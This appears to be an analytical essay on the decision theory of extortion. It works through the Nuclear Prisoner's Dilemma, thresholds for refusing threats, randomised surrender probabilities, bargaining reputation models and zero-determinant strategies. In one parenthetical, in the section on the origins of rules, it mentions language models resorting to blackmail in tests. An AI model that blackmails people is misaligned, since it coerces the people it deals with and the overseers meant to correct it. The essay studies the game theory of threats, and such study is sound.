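*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on how threats work, gives an example with rounder numbers. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. For Bob, R is 10,000, S is 9,000 and N is 0, so he should be a refuser if fewer than 10% of the Alices he might meet would press the button regardless. Alice's $500 is not in the formula and matters only because it gives a strategic Alice a reason to leave refusers alone.

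Changing one number at a time in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma moves the threshold a long way:

| Version of the game | R | S | N | Refuse if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 10 | 2 | −100 | 7.27% |
| Harm of −1,000 | 10 | 2 | −1,000 | 0.79% |
| Harm of −10,000 | 10 | 2 | −10,000 | 0.08% |
| Small demand | 10 | 9 | −100 | 0.91% |
| Crushing demand | 10 | −50 | −100 | 54.5% |

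If an explosion gives the target a payoff of −1,000, the target needs to be confident before holding out that fewer than eight in a thousand threateners are accidental, not just that they are fairly rare. The size of the demand matters just as much. A target gains far more by holding out against a demand for 60 than against a demand for 1. Strategic threateners could exploit this by asking for little, if accidental threateners with equally small demands were common enough to hide among.

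### Who counts towards x

The calculation assumes that every counterparty is either an accidental threatener or a strategic one that would extort the target if it paid. Real populations presumably also contain parties that would never extort anyone, so the 7.27% threshold should be applied to the accidental share of the parties that would extort a target that gives in, not of all counterparties. Suppose that out of 100 counterparties, 5 are accidental threateners, 15 are strategic and 80 cooperate with whoever cooperates with them. Accidental threateners are only 5% of the total, but they are 25% of the 20 extortionists, so the target does better by giving in. A refuser gets −500 from the 5 accidental threateners and 950 from the other 95 counterparties, an average of 4.5. A target that gives in gets 40 from the 20 extortionists and 800 from the rest, an average of 8.4. The 80 cooperators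 treat both targets the same way, so they should be left out of the comparison.

The strategic parties in the calculation behave much like what another commenter called a Prudent Extorter, which extorts vulnerable agents, cooperates with invulnerable ones that will cooperate back, and defects against the rest. A Naive Extorter applies the Nuke rule to everyone. Even if someone built it to profit from other targets, it blows up an agent that refuses, just as an accidental threatener would, so it belongs in x for this calculation.

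A strategic party might also treat a refuser worse than the commenter supposed. If it defects whenever it can't extort, a refuser gets 5 from it instead of 10, and the threshold falls to 3/105, or 2.86%.

Prediction errors lower the value of x at which refusing becomes the worse policy. Suppose strategic parties mistake 1% of refusers for targets that give in, and never make the opposite mistake. The refuser then gets −100 from all the accidental threateners and from 1% of the strategic ones, so refusing is the better policy only if x is below 6.34%. If strategic parties misjudge refusers more than 7.27% of the time, refusing is the worse policy even if there are no accidental threateners.

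The target is unlikely to know x exactly, but it doesn't need to. The value of refusing falls in a straight line as x rises, so only the average of the target's estimates matters. A target that is 90% sure that x is 1%, and otherwise thinks it is 50%, has an average estimate of 5.9% and should refuse. If it puts 15% on the gloomy possibility, the average is 8.35% and it should give in. In both cases the target thinks that x is very probably 1%, so the decision turns almost entirely on how seriously it takes the less likely estimate. (Which prior a target is entitled to use is a harder question, especially when threateners can influence it.)

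Finally, the commenter assumed that the target has no evidence about the rule's origin. If the code contained some trace of how the rule arose, the target could respond differently to rules that look accidental than to the rest.

### Why refusing looks wrong every time

Suppose that a target meets 1,000 counterparties, of which 5% are accidental threateners and the rest are strategic. The target loses 100 in each explosion, but the series continues. If it gives in, all 1,000 counterparties have the Nuke rule, and it collects 2 from each, for a total of 2,000. If it refuses, the 950 strategic counterparties leave their code unchanged and cooperate, so it gains 9,500 from them. It loses 5,000 to the 50 accidental threateners, for a total of 4,500.

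The refuser encounters the Nuke rule only 50 times, and each time giving in would have left it 102 better off. These refusals deter nobody, because an accidental threatener could not have been deterred. The policy worked in the other 950 encounters, but those look like ordinary cooperation with a counterparty that never had a Nuke rule. Someone who studied only the encounters where the target refused would therefore think the policy was disastrous.

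This is a selection effect, because a target's policy influences which counterparties turn up with the rule. The chance that a given rule is accidental is the share of accidental rules among all those the target meets. For a target that gives in, this is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. For a target that refuses, it is 50 out of 50, or 100%. The two targets should therefore reach opposite conclusions about where the rule came from, even if they have the same prior and are looking at identical code.

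A refuser still can't safely make an exception for accidental rules. Like an exception for threats made by mistake, it would cover every rule the refuser meets, and strategic counterparties would take advantage of it. Once they did, 95% of the rules the target met would be strategic. If it noticed this and went back to refusing, the strategic rules would disappear and the exception would look justified again. The target can go round this circle for as long as it likes, at least if it has to choose between always refusing and always giving in. (Giving in some of the time is another matter.)

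A target that updates on having found the rule avoids the circularity. It compares 2 with −100 and gives in, whatever probability it assigns to an accident. Because strategic counterparties can see this, it averages 2 per encounter, while the refuser averages 4.5.

Gauthier's defence of useful dispositions faced a similar problem. According to Parfit, Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make your life go better. After Parfit raised the case of the islander and the fatal coconut, Gauthier added the condition that you must still have reason to think that acquiring the disposition did make your life go better. You need not act on a disposition that has plainly failed, so Parfit's islander could rationally hand over the coconut.

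It would also allow a target to give in to the first Nuke rule it meets, since its policy has brought it no benefits yet and is about to make it lose 102. But a strategic threatener that knew about this condition could make the policy fail by installing the rule before the target had any successes. A target that had already had hundreds of peaceful encounters would be safer, because on Gauthier's revised view those past benefits still give it a reason to refuse. However, it would have to know that its policy was responsible for them, and it couldn't learn that from the encounters themselves.

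### Can a refuser call its situation unlikely?

*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, another LessWrong post, discusses the reply that an agent who refuses blackmail is extremely unlikely to face it. The post grants that this is a useful aid to intuition but points out that it won't mean much to someone who is already being blackmailed.

Once there are accidental threateners, the reply isn't even true. In the example above, the refuser finds the Nuke rule in one encounter out of twenty. It can't conclude that the situation is impossible, or that it must be a copy in some threatener's head. Somebody really is about to blow it up, and its only reason to refuse is that a policy of refusing does well on average.

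The post argues that refusing at this point makes sense only if you hold some unusual view of reality. You might think that your choice also settles what happens in other branches of reality, that refusing makes it the case that the blackmail never happened, or that you could be the abstract computation that determines whether the blackmail happens rather than the physical creature experiencing it. The idea that refusing undoes the blackmail is the hardest to reconcile with an accidental threatener, because its rule never depended on the target and refusing can't make the blackmail go away. The idea of other branches fits better, since a target that cares about all the branches accepts −100 in the 5% where the threatener is accidental in order to get 10 in the other 95%.

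Such a target must keep the weight on an accident at 5%, even though a refuser who finds the rule can be certain it is an accident. If the discovery raises that weight even to 8%, refusing is worth 1.2 and the target should give in. The post makes the same point about FDT, that updating even a little on what you see pushes you towards paying more often than the theory recommends.

Wolfgang Schwarz would regard this as a reason to doubt the theory. But he also thinks it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent meant to do well over its whole life, and the threshold answers that question. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he warns that the engineer's answer depends on the environment, and gives the example of a world where someone sets out to punish FDT agents. Accidental threateners are a less contrived example. If they make up 10% of counterparties and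 the rest are strategic, refusers average −1 and targets that give in average 2, even though nobody is trying to punish refusers.

### Cooperating with a rock

Soares gives an example without threats in which the right act also depends on everyone the agent might meet. An LDT agent normally defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. But suppose only 10% of its opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate with an agent only if it cooperates with them and would also cooperate with a rock.

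With the payoffs used here, an agent that defects against rocks gets 15 from each rock. All its other opponents defect against it, so it can get at most 5 from each of them, and it averages 6. An agent that cooperates with rocks gets 10 from everyone. The agent should therefore cooperate with a rock, even when it knows the rock will cooperate anyway. It gives up 5 each time, but the policy is worthwhile as long as rocks make up less than half of its opponents.

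You therefore can't always decide what to do just from knowing exactly what you are facing. The refuser loses 102 against each accidental threatener, and the cooperator loses 5 against each rock. Both losses are worth accepting because other parties respond to the agent's policy.

Soares doesn't expect real agents to be kind to rocks, because he doubts that many of the parties they deal with will care. He also accepts that an LDT agent could give in to someone foolish enough to carry out threats that don't work. It would do so if nobody else it might plausibly meet would then have a reason to rewrite themselves, hide the traces and exploit it. In the formula, this is the case where x is 1. He guesses that plenty of others would have such a reason, and that an agent that gave in to supposedly evolved threats could lose most of what it has.

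He weights the parties by their resources rather than by their number, which can reverse the answer. If accidental threateners make up 10% of encounters and the stakes are the same in every encounter, giving in is better. But if encounters with strategic parties are worth twice as much, cooperation with them brings 20 and giving in to them brings 4. Refusing then averages 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 20 = 8, while giving in averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8.

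### Economists' "irrational types"

Economists have long studied bargainers and firms that might be stubborn by nature or only pretending. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from the game theorist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a monopolist that faces one potential competitor after another. If a competitor enters and the monopolist puts up with it, the competitor gains b, a number between 0 and 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights, the competitor gets b − 1 and the monopolist gets −1. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets more than 1.

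The monopolist has no reason to fight the last entrant, since there is nobody left to scare off, so the last one enters. Fighting the second-last entrant then can't deter anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier entrant. Yet one would expect the monopolist to fight the first few to scare off the rest.

Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. This gives a weak monopolist a reason to fight too, because backing down would reveal that it is weak. In their example, b is 1/2 and the competitors initially put the chance that the monopolist is strong at 10%. If there are 100 competitors, the first 97 stay out. The third-from-last competitor enters, and a weak monopolist fights it with probability 1/3. A fight raises the remaining competitors' estimate from 10% to 25%, and another fight would raise it to 50%. A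 weak monopolist never fights the last competitor.

The stubborn incumbents in Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) are closer to accidental threateners. An ordinary incumbent always loses by fighting in any single market, but entrants suspect that the one they face might be following a simple fixed rule, such as always fighting. Even a very small suspicion makes fighting an effective deterrent. As the suspicion shrinks towards zero, the probability that any fight takes place also falls towards zero, but the probability that fighting would deter entry does not.

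In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) applied the idea to two people dividing a surplus. Each might be an irrational type who insists on a certain share and never accepts less. A rational player picks one of these types to imitate, and then each player waits for the other to give way.

Suppose that both players demand 60%, each has a 1% chance of being truly stubborn, and each discounts the future at 5% a week. A player who gives way now gets 40%, so one who waits a week before giving way loses about 2 percentage points. Waiting is as good as giving way now if there is a 10% chance that the opponent will give way during the week, because the player would then gain 20 points. In equilibrium, each player gives way at about that rate. A player who is still holding out after 23 weeks is about 10% likely to be stubborn, and after 46 weeks is almost certain to be.

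Much the same happens when a refuser meets the Nuke rule, since the other player is then almost certainly of a type that was rare at the outset. In the bargaining model this change is gradual, as rational players give up, but with readable code it is immediate because strategic threateners never installed the rule.

A bargainer can benefit greatly from a small chance of being stubborn. Fanning and Wolitzky (2022), in their survey *Reputational Bargaining*, describe an earlier result by Roger Myerson, in which one of two bargainers has a small chance of being committed to a fixed share. If both are patient, that bargainer gets at least roughly the fixed share, even if the other is more patient. People seem to grasp this advantage. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory with stubborn types added, their subjects imitated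 those types.

All these imitators can stop imitating. A weak monopolist can tolerate the next entrant, and a rational bargainer can accept 40%. In Ekmekci and Zhang's (2021) *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, players can also threaten to force a resolution of the dispute. One type never concedes and issues an ultimatum at every opportunity, while the other can concede, wait or bluff. Someone who receives an ultimatum has good reason to ask which type sent it, because calling a bluff may work.

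The target in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma would face this problem if strategic threateners only pretended to have the Nuke rule, hiding their real code and simply defecting when the target defected. The target would then get 5 by defecting against a pretender and −100 by defecting against an accidental threatener. If q is the probability it puts on an accident after everything it has seen, it should hold out when 5(1 − q) − 100q is greater than 2, or when q is below 2.86%. Any further evidence about the threatener's type would be useful, even at the last moment.

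A strategic program that actually installs the Nuke rule, instead of only pretending to, will follow it as rigidly as the accidental program does. The target gets −100 by refusing either one, so once the rule is installed, learning its origin would not change which act gives the target the better outcome.

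## Can giving in some of the time do better than always or never?

Always giving in attracts strategic threateners, while always refusing gets the target blown up by every accidental threatener it meets. The 7.27% threshold determines which policy is better, but a target can also give in some of the time, for example by rolling a die when it finds the Nuke rule and refusing only on a six. This idea comes from discussions of how to respond to an unfair offer.

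### Unfair offers

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who rejects everything below $5 gets fair offers from proposers who know its policy. But it gets nothing from anyone who offers less, even by honest mistake. Two players whose ideas of a fair share differ by one cent could both get nothing.

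Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looked for a policy between always giving in and never giving in. He imagined four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose the other player insists on defecting in one round while you cooperate in all four, which gives you 9 and it 14. He thought you should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because players who can read your code would otherwise never offer you anything better.

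But the other player might sincerely believe that a fair division gives you 11 and it 13. If you accepted that, you would reward people for adopting ideas of fairness that favor them. Yudkowsky suggested settling on 10 for you and 11 for the other player instead. Both of you do better than 8, but the other player gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting your idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by insisting on its own. His rule was to accept an unfair bargain only if it leaves the other side worse off than a fair one would.

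One commenter pointed out that you could get a similar result by randomizing. If you accept the 11–13 division with 80% probability and otherwise defect throughout, the other player averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under a fair bargain, while you average 10.4. Someone objected that this was still exploitable, since you do worse than under a fair bargain and the other player doesn't. You can fix this by accepting slightly less often, so that the other player also does slightly worse than under a fair bargain.

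Yudkowsky later recommended a randomised response of this kind in the Ultimatum Game. If the proposer demands $6 of the $10, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to offer an even split. The responder averages about $3.33, whereas it would get nothing by strictly refusing. If the proposer demands $9, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, which is still more than half the time.

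Yudkowsky also wants the responder's chance of accepting to fall further below the limit as the demand grows, because a proposer would otherwise earn about the same on average by demanding $6 or $9. The rejections are meant to make unfair demands unprofitable, not to take revenge, and rejecting more often than that requires would waste money that the two players could have shared.

People in laboratory Ultimatum Games reject low offers more often than this. In one set of results, they accepted $4 in 79% of cases, close to the limit of 83%, but accepted $3 in only 45%, where the limit would be 71%. They may have good reason to do so if proposers can't tell responders apart. When some responders accept almost anything, low offers can be profitable on average unless everyone else rejects them more often.

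### Chicken and stones

In 2024 Mikhail Samin, a LessWrong user, extended this approach to threats. One of his examples was Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each driver on average.

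Suppose the other driver has committed to going straight. If you swerve with probability p, their average payoff is 5p − 100(1 − p), which is less than the 2 they would average by tossing the coin as long as p is below 102/105, or 97.1%. Samin therefore recommends swerving 97% of the time. The other driver then averages 1.85. You average −3.97, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but much better than the −100 from never swerving.

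Samin would respond the same way to a stone with "Threat" written on it, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on his. He thinks you should respond to what the other player does and ignore its internal workings, because fewer people will then throw stones at you.

A commenter objected that a driver should obviously swerve if a boulder rolls into the road or an animal too stupid to think about drivers runs out. Samin replied that by "stone" he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. He agreed that an agent should swerve to avoid a real boulder, provided that swerving doesn't cause more boulders to come its way.

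With this reply, it matters again where the boulder came from. You should always get out of the way of a natural boulder, but slightly less than always if somebody rolled it because you would move.

### The best surrender probability

A commenter in CronoDAS's thread *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* suggested using Samin's approach against the Nuke rule. Nobody there calculated how often the target should give in, so the figures below are an original calculation that applies the approach to the game's payoffs.

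Let p be the surrender probability, the chance that the target gives in when it finds the rule. A strategic threatener gets 10 by leaving its code alone. If it installs the rule, it gets 15 when the target gives in and −100 when the target refuses, so it averages

15p − 100(1 − p) = 115p − 100.

This is more than 10 only if p is greater than 110/115, or about 95.7%. If the target gives in slightly less often than that, strategic threateners have no reason to install the rule.

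An accidental threatener has the rule anyway. With a surrender probability of 22/23, the target's average payoff against it is

(22/23) × 2 + (1/23) × (−100) = −56/23 ≈ −2.43.

Suppose accidental threateners make up a share x of the parties that would extort a target that always gives in. A target that gives in some of the time then averages 10(1 − x) − 2.43x, or 10 − 12.43x. This is better than always giving in, which averages 2, when x is below about 64%. It is also better than always refusing, which averages 10 − 110x, for every x above zero.

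| Share of accidental threateners (x) | Always refuse | Give in just under 22/23 of the time | Always give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.4 | 2 |
| 10% | −1 | 8.8 | 2 |
| 50% | −45 | 3.8 | 2 |
| 70% | −67 | 1.3 | 2 |

In 1,000 encounters that include 50 accidental threateners, a target that always refuses suffers 50 explosions. A target that randomises between refusing and giving in suffers about two, and the other 950 parties still leave it alone. Rare refusals are enough to deter strategic threateners because such a threatener loses as much from one failed extortion as it gains from 22 successful ones.

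The target only has to choose between giving in with a probability just below the limit and giving in every time. Below the limit, giving in more often helps against accidental threateners without tempting strategic ones, so the target should give in with a probability just below it. Above the limit, strategic threateners install the rule too, so the target may as well give in every time. Always refusing is never better than randomising, and is equally good only if there are no accidental threateners.

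Even then, randomising protects the target from threateners' mistakes. If 1% of strategic parties wrongly expect the target to be an easy victim, randomising raises its average against strategic parties from 8.9 to 9.88.

A commenter asked whether anyone could derive Samin's recommendations from a formal version of LDT. Yudkowsky has said that he was describing properties a solution should have and had no good way to derive one from first principles. The derivation is easy here because the target fixes its policy first and a strategic threatener then chooses the best response for itself. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that threateners will adapt to the target's policy in this way.

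### How the payoffs change the answer

Randomising works well in this game because an explosion is as bad for the threatener as for the target. If the explosion left the threatener with 0 instead of −100, the threatener would average 15p from extortion, and the surrender probability p would have to stay below 2/3. The target would then average −32 against accidental threateners, and randomising would be better than always giving in only if x were below about 19%.

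| Version of the game | Highest safe surrender probability | Target's average against accidental threateners | Randomising beats always giving in if x is below | Always refusing beats always giving in if x is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 95.7% | −2.43 | 64.3% | 7.27% |
| Explosion leaves threatener with 0 | 66.7% | −32 | 19.0% | 7.27% |
| Explosion gives target −1,000 | 95.7% | −41.57 | 15.5% | 0.79% |
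| Explosion gives both −1,000 | 99.5% | −2.94 | 61.8% | 0.79% |
| Threatener defects when it can't extort | 91.3% | −6.87 | 25.3% | 2.86% |

Making the explosion ten times worse for both sides hardly affects the randomising target, because although each explosion hurts it more, a much smaller chance of one is enough to deter strategic threateners. A threatener that can do great harm while barely harming itself is more dangerous to the target. In the extreme case, carrying out the threat leaves the threatener with 10, the same as if it had never made the threat, so any chance of surrender makes extortion profitable. The target can then deter the threatener only by always refusing, and the threshold returns to 7.27%.

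### Leaving a margin

If the target gives in exactly 22/23 of the time, a strategic threatener does equally well whether it installs the rule or leaves its code alone. The target gets −2.43 if the threatener installs the rule and 10 if it doesn't, so the target's payoff depends heavily on how the threatener breaks the tie.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this kind of fragility is normal. They studied games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before responding, much as the threatener reads the target's code before responding. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one the leader has a single best commitment. Whenever that commitment involves chance, the follower has another response that is equally good for the follower but worse for the leader.

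The target can break the tie by sacrificing a tiny amount, but a threatener that is careless, or willing to accept a small loss, may still choose the harmful response. If the target gives in 95.6% of the time, a strategic threatener loses only 0.06 by installing the rule, so a rounding error or a mild dislike of the target might be enough to make it do so. The threatener would lose 0.75 if the target gave in 95% of the time, and 6.5 at 90%. When accidental threateners are rare, the target loses little by leaving a margin of this size. If x is 5%, the target loses only about 0.29 per encounter by lowering its surrender probability to 90%.

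The target needs a larger margin if threateners can't read individual targets' code and know only how often targets give in on average. Yudkowsky similarly said in the comments on his 2013 post that the penalty for unfairness has to be steep enough to outweigh the temptation from a few agents who accept bad deals. If half of all targets always give in to the Nuke rule, the other half can safely give in at most 91.3% of the time. If more than 95.7% of targets always give in, the rest can't deter a threatener even by always refusing.

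### What if the payoffs are unknown?

You can learn from the threatener's code what it will do, but not necessarily how much it would mind an explosion. Samin advises refusing if you know nothing about the threatener's payoffs. If you know something about them, you can give in with a probability low enough that you are certain it doesn't encourage threats.

A commenter thought this was hard to reconcile with his advice about the stone, since a stone has no payoffs. The relevant payoffs, however, are those of whoever might have made the stone. Similarly, a target that finds a Nuke rule needs to know how bad an explosion would be for the strategic parties who might install the same rule. It can ignore how an accidental threatener feels about explosions, because that threatener isn't deciding anything.

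Threateners have a reason to mislead the target about how bad an explosion would be for them. A threatener that would get 0 from an explosion benefits if the target thinks the threatener would get −100. The target then gives in 95.7% of the time, and the threatener averages 14.3 from extortion.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) analysed this sort of pretence in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. In their example, a ranger can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time, and a poacher chooses where to strike. A successful raid on the first area is worth either 3 or 1 to the poacher, depending on black-market prices. If it is worth 3, the ranger's best plan is to patrol that area three quarters of the time, which holds the poacher's average payoff to 0. If it is worth 1, she should patrol it half the time. So a poacher who stands to gain 3 behaves as if a raid were worth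 only 1, gets the lighter patrol, and averages 1.

The solution is to plan the responses to both types together. The ranger can make a tiny change to the lighter patrol so that the less keen poacher prefers to raid the second area. The keener poacher would then have to raid there too to pass as less keen, and would do worse as a result. The change lowers the ranger's payoff against the less keen poacher by only 0.005. But Gan and colleagues found that, in general, even approximating the best policy of this kind is computationally hard.

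A target that sees identical Nuke rules can't separate the types in this way, so it must choose one surrender probability for all of them. A probability just under 2/3 deters every strategic party. Raising it to just under 22/23 reduces explosions with accidental threateners, but lets threateners with little to lose extort the target. If x is 5%, the higher probability is better as long as fewer than about one in eight strategic parties would get 0 from an explosion.

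### What if the threatener can try again?

The Ultimatum Game allows only one offer. If the proposer can make another after a rejection, it can first demand $9, which a responder using Yudkowsky's rule accepts roughly half the time, and then offer an even split if the responder refuses. The proposer then averages about 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = $7, and the responder about $3. Samin gave this example in reply to a commenter who had suggested that a responder who rejects one unfair offer should refuse to consider any more unfair offers. That doesn't help, because the second offer is fair.

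Samin would reject the first offer, explain his policy, and warn that he might reject an unfair second offer for good. Alternatively, he would haggle until the proposer wouldn't improve its offer, and only then leave the decision to chance. The commenter replied that people can have honest reasons to come back with a better offer. They may have tried their alternative and been disappointed, or learned something about what the goods are worth. A responder that never reopens negotiations misses these deals, and the commenter couldn't see how to allow them without becoming exploitable again.

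The Nuke button ends the game, so a threatener that presses it can't try again. But if the threatener could withdraw the rule after a refusal and cooperate instead, it would get 15 if the target gave in and 10 otherwise, so it could never lose by trying. The target should always refuse such a threatener, and can do so safely.

Giving in at random is more dangerous if the threatener repeats its demand before pressing Nuke and the target makes a new random choice each time. If the target gives in with probability 22/23 each time, two demands raise the total chance of surrender to 99.8%, well above the limit. The target should therefore make one random choice for the whole dispute and stick to it.

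### What if the parties disagree about what is fair?

Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumed that the agent had some "magical" way to identify a fair outcome. Utilities have no common scale, so you can't split them evenly.

Honest disagreements can cost both sides money. If the proposer sincerely believes it deserves $6 and the responder thinks $5 is fair, their deal fails about one time in six. One commenter on Samin's proposal worried that in complicated negotiations the result could be almost as bad as never giving in. The responder could revise its idea of fairness after repeated failures, but others might then cause failures on purpose.

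Another suggestion, from the comments on the 2013 post, was to give each side the payoff that the other considers fair for it. In the four-round example, you would get 11 and the other player 12, so both would do better than with Yudkowsky's compromise of 10 and 11. But the other player's idea of fairness would determine only your payoff, so that player could lower your share, or threaten to, without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the other player loses a little whenever it asks you to accept less.

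Fairness matters less when the target faces a threat, because the limit on the surrender probability depends on what the threatener would get without the threat. A strategic threatener may feel that it deserves 12, but if it would otherwise get 10, a surrender probability just below 22/23 (about 95.7%) still deters it. But the target has to know whether the threatener would otherwise cooperate or defect, since the limit falls to 91.3% if it would defect.

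### Will anyone believe the random choice?

The threatener must not be able to predict the random choice. If the target's code generates its random numbers by a fixed calculation, the threatener can run the same calculation and install the rule only when the target is going to give in. The target then gets 2 in 22 of 23 cases and 10 in the remaining one, an average of 2.35, barely better than always giving in.

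The target also has to follow through when the random choice is to refuse, which happens about one time in 23. A CDT target that moves first would give in anyway, so a threatener that had read its code would put the probability of surrender at 100%. Randomising makes refusals rarer, but Schwarz's and Parfit's objections still apply to each one.

People can't publish their source code, and one reader asked Samin how anyone could use his policy in real life without being accused of gambling with lives. Samin suggested that a public record of past decisions might replace a visible roll of the dice. The record would have to be long, because a target that gives in 22 times out of 23 has a 41% chance of giving in to 20 threats in a row, which would make its record identical to that of a target that always gives in.

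## Does a policy produced by evolution or training count as accidental?

The threshold calculation covered only threateners that predict the target perfectly and those that have the Nuke rule by accident. CronoDAS then asked about a threatener in neither group, which installed the rule for profit but never considered this particular target. Should the target treat that rule as accidental?

One proposed answer is that the target should work out how far the other party's procedure depends on the target's own, and then calculate the expected value. Knowing that a rule evolved or came out of training doesn't settle how strong that dependence is. Evolution and training both select for policies that succeed. Even if nobody planned a Nuke rule, it may have spread because targets gave in to it, in which case it would not have spread among targets who refused.

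### From design to noise

Five programs could have identical Nuke rules with different origins. Someone wrote the first after running this target's code and seeing that it would give in. The second program's author had only read that 99% of targets give in. A training process produced the third by trying many rules against many targets and keeping the one that scored best. The fourth learned to retaliate against vandals in another game and now treats every failure to cooperate as vandalism. The fifth has the rule because of a copying error.

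| Origin of the rule | Would it exist if only this target refused? | Would it exist if most targets refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at this target | no | no |
| Aimed at targets in general | yes | no |
| Selected because it paid | yes | probably not |
| By-product of something else | yes | yes |
| Noise | yes | yes |

Only the program aimed at this target is responsive to it. Any of the other four will blow up a single target that refuses. But targets as a group could have prevented the programs that someone aimed at targets in general, and probably those that training selected.

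Real cases can move between these rows. If a training process used copies of the target as practice partners, the rule it selected depends on this target after all. A by-product can also become strategic. Suppose that the owner of the program that hates vandals notices that it keeps winning 15 instead of 10, and decides not to fix it. The rule began as an accident, but it is still there because targets give in. (Language models that resort to blackmail in tests could belong in several of these rows.)

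### The unresponsive share

Nobody in the thread turned the advice about dependence into a formula, but the earlier calculation is easy to extend. Let x again be the share of accidental threateners among the parties that would extort a target that gives in. Let a be the share of the strategic ones that respond to this target. The rest install the rule whatever this target does, so the unresponsive share is

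x + (1 − x)(1 − a).

If x is 2% and a is 90%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%, which is above the 7.27% limit. Always refusing is therefore worse than always giving in, even though only one rule in fifty arose by accident. The table shows the target's average payoff for other values of a, with x still at 2%.

| Strategic threateners that respond (a) | Unresponsive share | Always refuse | Give in just under 22/23 of the time | Always give in |
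|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 7.8 | 9.8 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9% | 2.4 | 9.1 | 2 |
| 90% | 11.8% | −3.0 | 8.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 51.0% | −46.1 | 3.7 | 2 |
| 25% | 75.5% | −73.1 | 0.6 | 2 |

A target that always refuses needs about 94.6% of strategic threateners to respond to it, and would need 92.7% even if there were no accidents. A target that randomises needs only about 36%, because it rarely refuses the threateners it can't influence.

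The formula also covers a threatener that is only partly responsive. If it reads the target's code nine times out of ten and otherwise assumes that the target will give in, it counts as 0.9 of a responsive threatener.

### Deterring threateners that don't look

The share of targets that refuse still affects whether extortion is worthwhile for a threatener that treats all targets alike. By the same arithmetic that gave the 22/23 bound, extortion stops being worthwhile once more than 1/23 of targets (about 4.3%) refuse.

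Targets can therefore deter such threateners much more easily together than alone. Suppose 400 of 10,000 targets refuse. One more refuser deters nobody, and gets −100 instead of 2 each time it meets the rule. But if a single program runs in 100 of the other targets, it can raise the number of refusers to 500 by refusing, and extortion is no longer worthwhile against any of the 10,000. That program should count these threateners as responsive. If only 200 other targets refused, the program's 100 copies would not be enough to deter the same threateners, and it should count them as unresponsive.

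Targets can rely on others to refuse. Once threateners no longer gain from extortion, a target that gives in gets 10 from everyone, just as a refuser does, and does 102 better than a refuser if it meets an accidental threatener. If threateners never look at individual targets, selection among targets will never favour refusers. The share of refusers can then drift below 1/23, and threateners will gain from extortion again.

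However, threateners have a strong reason to read each target before installing the rule. When 10% of targets refuse, a threatener that installs the rule blindly averages 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5. One that reads first averages 14.5, minus whatever reading takes off the payoff. If reading lowers the payoff by 0.1, it beats installing the rule blindly when more than about 0.1% of targets refuse, and beats never installing it when fewer than 98% do. So where code is easy to read, competition among threateners should push a close to 100%. The 11.8% example is more worrying where reading is slow, unreliable or impossible.

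The 98% limit suggests a further difficulty, which *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality* (Rtischev, 2012) analysed in general. In its model, one population moves first and another responds. Leaders can give up a little of their payoff to see how a responder makes decisions, and responders can give up a little of theirs to be visible. Earlier models had assumed that neither reduced payoffs, and found that everyone ends up committed to a good rule. Rtischev found that this can't last once there is any reduction. If every responder is visibly committed, a leader does better by not looking, and once leaders stop looking, responders have no reason to stay visible or committed. The only stable uniform population is one in which nobody looks, is visible or commits. Committed types can still survive in a mixed population, but their share keeps rising and falling around a fixed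 point.

### Extortion in evolving populations

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a form of extortion in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, played over and over without a Nuke button. Their extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with one of four fixed probabilities, depending on what the two players did. For some choices of these probabilities, it can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call these zero-determinant strategies. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the condition for extortion as

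extortioner's score − P = χ × (opponent's score − P), with χ greater than 1,

where P is the payoff from mutual defection. If χ is 2, the extortioner always gains twice as much over mutual defection as its opponent does.

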